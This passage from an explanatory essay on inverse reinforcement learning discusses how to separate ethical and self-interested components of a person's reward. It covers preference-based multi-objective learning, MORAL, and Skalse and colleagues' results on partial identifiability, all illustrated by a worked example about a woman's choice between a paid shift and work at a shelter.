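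Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested it in two simulations. In one, about firefighters, the hard part was learning what each value meant. In the other, agents chose routes through a road network modelled on Shanghai's, and the hard part was learning the weights, because the values were correlated. If the fastest road is usually also the safest, a driver who takes it reveals little about whether they care more about speed or safety. Separating S from E is hard for the same reason when someone's job is both well paid and useful.

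*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, by Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), learns the components and the weights together, and sorts people into groups with similar weights. For each pair of action sequences, every person says which they prefer overall and which is better by each separate value. The paper scores the result in two ways:

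- *Representativeness* is the share of overall preferences that the learned model ranks as the person did.
- *Coherence* is the same share for judgements about a single value, averaged over people and values.

An analyst who wants to know about motives needs the second score, coherence. If we treat the two contexts in the example as two people and compare single days, the model in the middle row reproduces every overall preference, so its representativeness is 1. It ranks all three pairs of days correctly by S, but gets one of the three wrong by E because it puts driving above the shelter. Five of the six rankings are correct, so its coherence is 0.83. A researcher who checked only behaviour would miss this mistake.

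Comparisons of single days would still miss the error in the last row, where both components rank the days correctly but assign them the wrong values. Comparisons of longer sequences can reveal it. For example, we could ask the woman whether three days at the shelter and one paid shift are ethically better than four days of driving patients. The true E is 30 for the first sequence and 32 for the second, so she would say the driving is better. The model in the last row assigns them 37.3 and 33.5, so it wrongly ranks the first sequence higher.

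Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prefer comparisons to demonstrations partly because a demonstration shows only what a person likes best. A reward function learned from it may identify the best course of action but rank the others badly. Their method also assumes that people nearly agree about what each value means and differ mainly in how much weight they give it. That may be true of doctors judging patient safety, but it is less plausible for fairness, since Carpenter and Robbett's raters disagreed about what was fair when the chooser was the poorer person. People also still give up nothing when they say which option is ethically better.

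MORAL, an earlier method published in 2022 by Markus Peschl and colleagues, combined the same kinds of data in another order. It learned a reward function from each of several sets of demonstrations, then collected pairwise comparisons to find the weights. The components are interpretable if each set of demonstrations follows a single norm, which again assumes a pure demonstrator. *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (2025) sets out a framework for inferring several rewards from comparisons that contain errors.

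Adding comparisons helps separate the components of the reward only if the comparisons concern those components. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove that two sources of data are more informative together than either alone when each resolves some ambiguity that the other leaves. But the answer to "which of these do you prefer?" depends only on the total reward. It can help show whether the woman likes the walk or the work at the shelter, but not whether she likes the work because it is right. The question "which of these is ethically better?" is at least about E.

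### When the ambiguity does no harm

An observer may not need the true reward. Skalse and colleagues state the condition exactly. Let f(R) be the data that a reward function R would produce with unlimited observation, and let g(R) be whatever the observer wants to compute from it, such as the best policy. The remaining ambiguity is harmless if

f(R) = f(R′) implies g(R) = g(R′)

for every pair of reward functions. In words, any two rewards that fit the same data must lead to the same answer.

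The two accounts of the walk to the shelter pass this test for a robot that only has to act for the woman in her present circumstances. They differ by *potential shaping*, which adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to each reward, for some function Φ, and never changes which policies are optimal. Here Φ is 5 at the shelter and 0 everywhere else, so the reward for the walk rises by 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and the reward for everything she does at the shelter falls by 5.

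Skalse and colleagues find that the ambiguity in most kinds of data doesn't prevent a machine from computing a best policy in the same environment. Error-free comparisons are an exception because they show the order of the options but not how much better one is than another, which matters when outcomes are uncertain.

Changing the environment can make harmless ambiguity harmful. Suppose a trip's reward depends on whether the shelter turns out to be open, which it is half the time. Rewards of 4 if it is open and 0 if it is closed have the same average as rewards of 1 and 3, so the woman would behave identically under either. If the shelter starts opening 90 per cent of the time, the averages become 3.6 and 1.2. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the dynamics change in enough states, the data may put essentially no limit on the average rewards there. (Cao and colleagues avoid this particular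 problem by letting rewards depend only on the state and the action.)

Even when demonstrations don't identify the reward, they can sometimes determine the best policy in a new environment. Rolland and colleagues simulated a grid with a wind that no one could influence, so no number of experts could identify the reward. But observing four experts in different winds was enough to work out the best policy for any other distribution of winds. Rolland and colleagues also give a rank condition for checking in advance whether this will work for a particular new environment.

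The same test applies to S and E. A machine needs R₁ to act as the woman does when she is alone, and R₂ to act as she does with a friend. To act for her in a setting that counts as halfway between the two, it can use ½R₁ + ½R₂. All three pairs in the table of weights reproduce R₁ and R₂, so driving patients has the highest reward in that setting under each pair.

A machine meant to follow E alone has to go beyond anything the woman has done. The pairs in the table then give different results, and the machine might drive patients when she would think it right to be at the shelter. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) draw a similar distinction between using IRL to understand a person, which requires knowing that person's true motives, and using it to imitate them, which doesn't.

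They add that the observer's model of how rewards produce behaviour will inevitably be somewhat wrong. For example, most IRL methods ignore that people discount future rewards inconsistently and avoid risk. Learning the model from the same data does not easily solve this problem. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that a learner who looks for the simplest combination of a reward function and a model of behaviour will always have degenerate solutions available. The woman's paid shifts could be the choices of someone who values money, or the repeated mistakes of someone whose only reward is E.

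A machine can still sometimes follow E without completely separating it from self-interest. Suppose the observer is confident in the weighted-sum model and that ethics counts for more when the woman is with a friend. For any u, E is 3 − 5u for the paid shift and 7 + 5u for the shelter, so every E that fits her behaviour ranks the shelter higher. A machine choosing between those two on ethical grounds can send her to the shelter without knowing u. If driving patients is also possible, the answer depends on whether u is above 0.16, and the machine should ask her which option she thinks is right.
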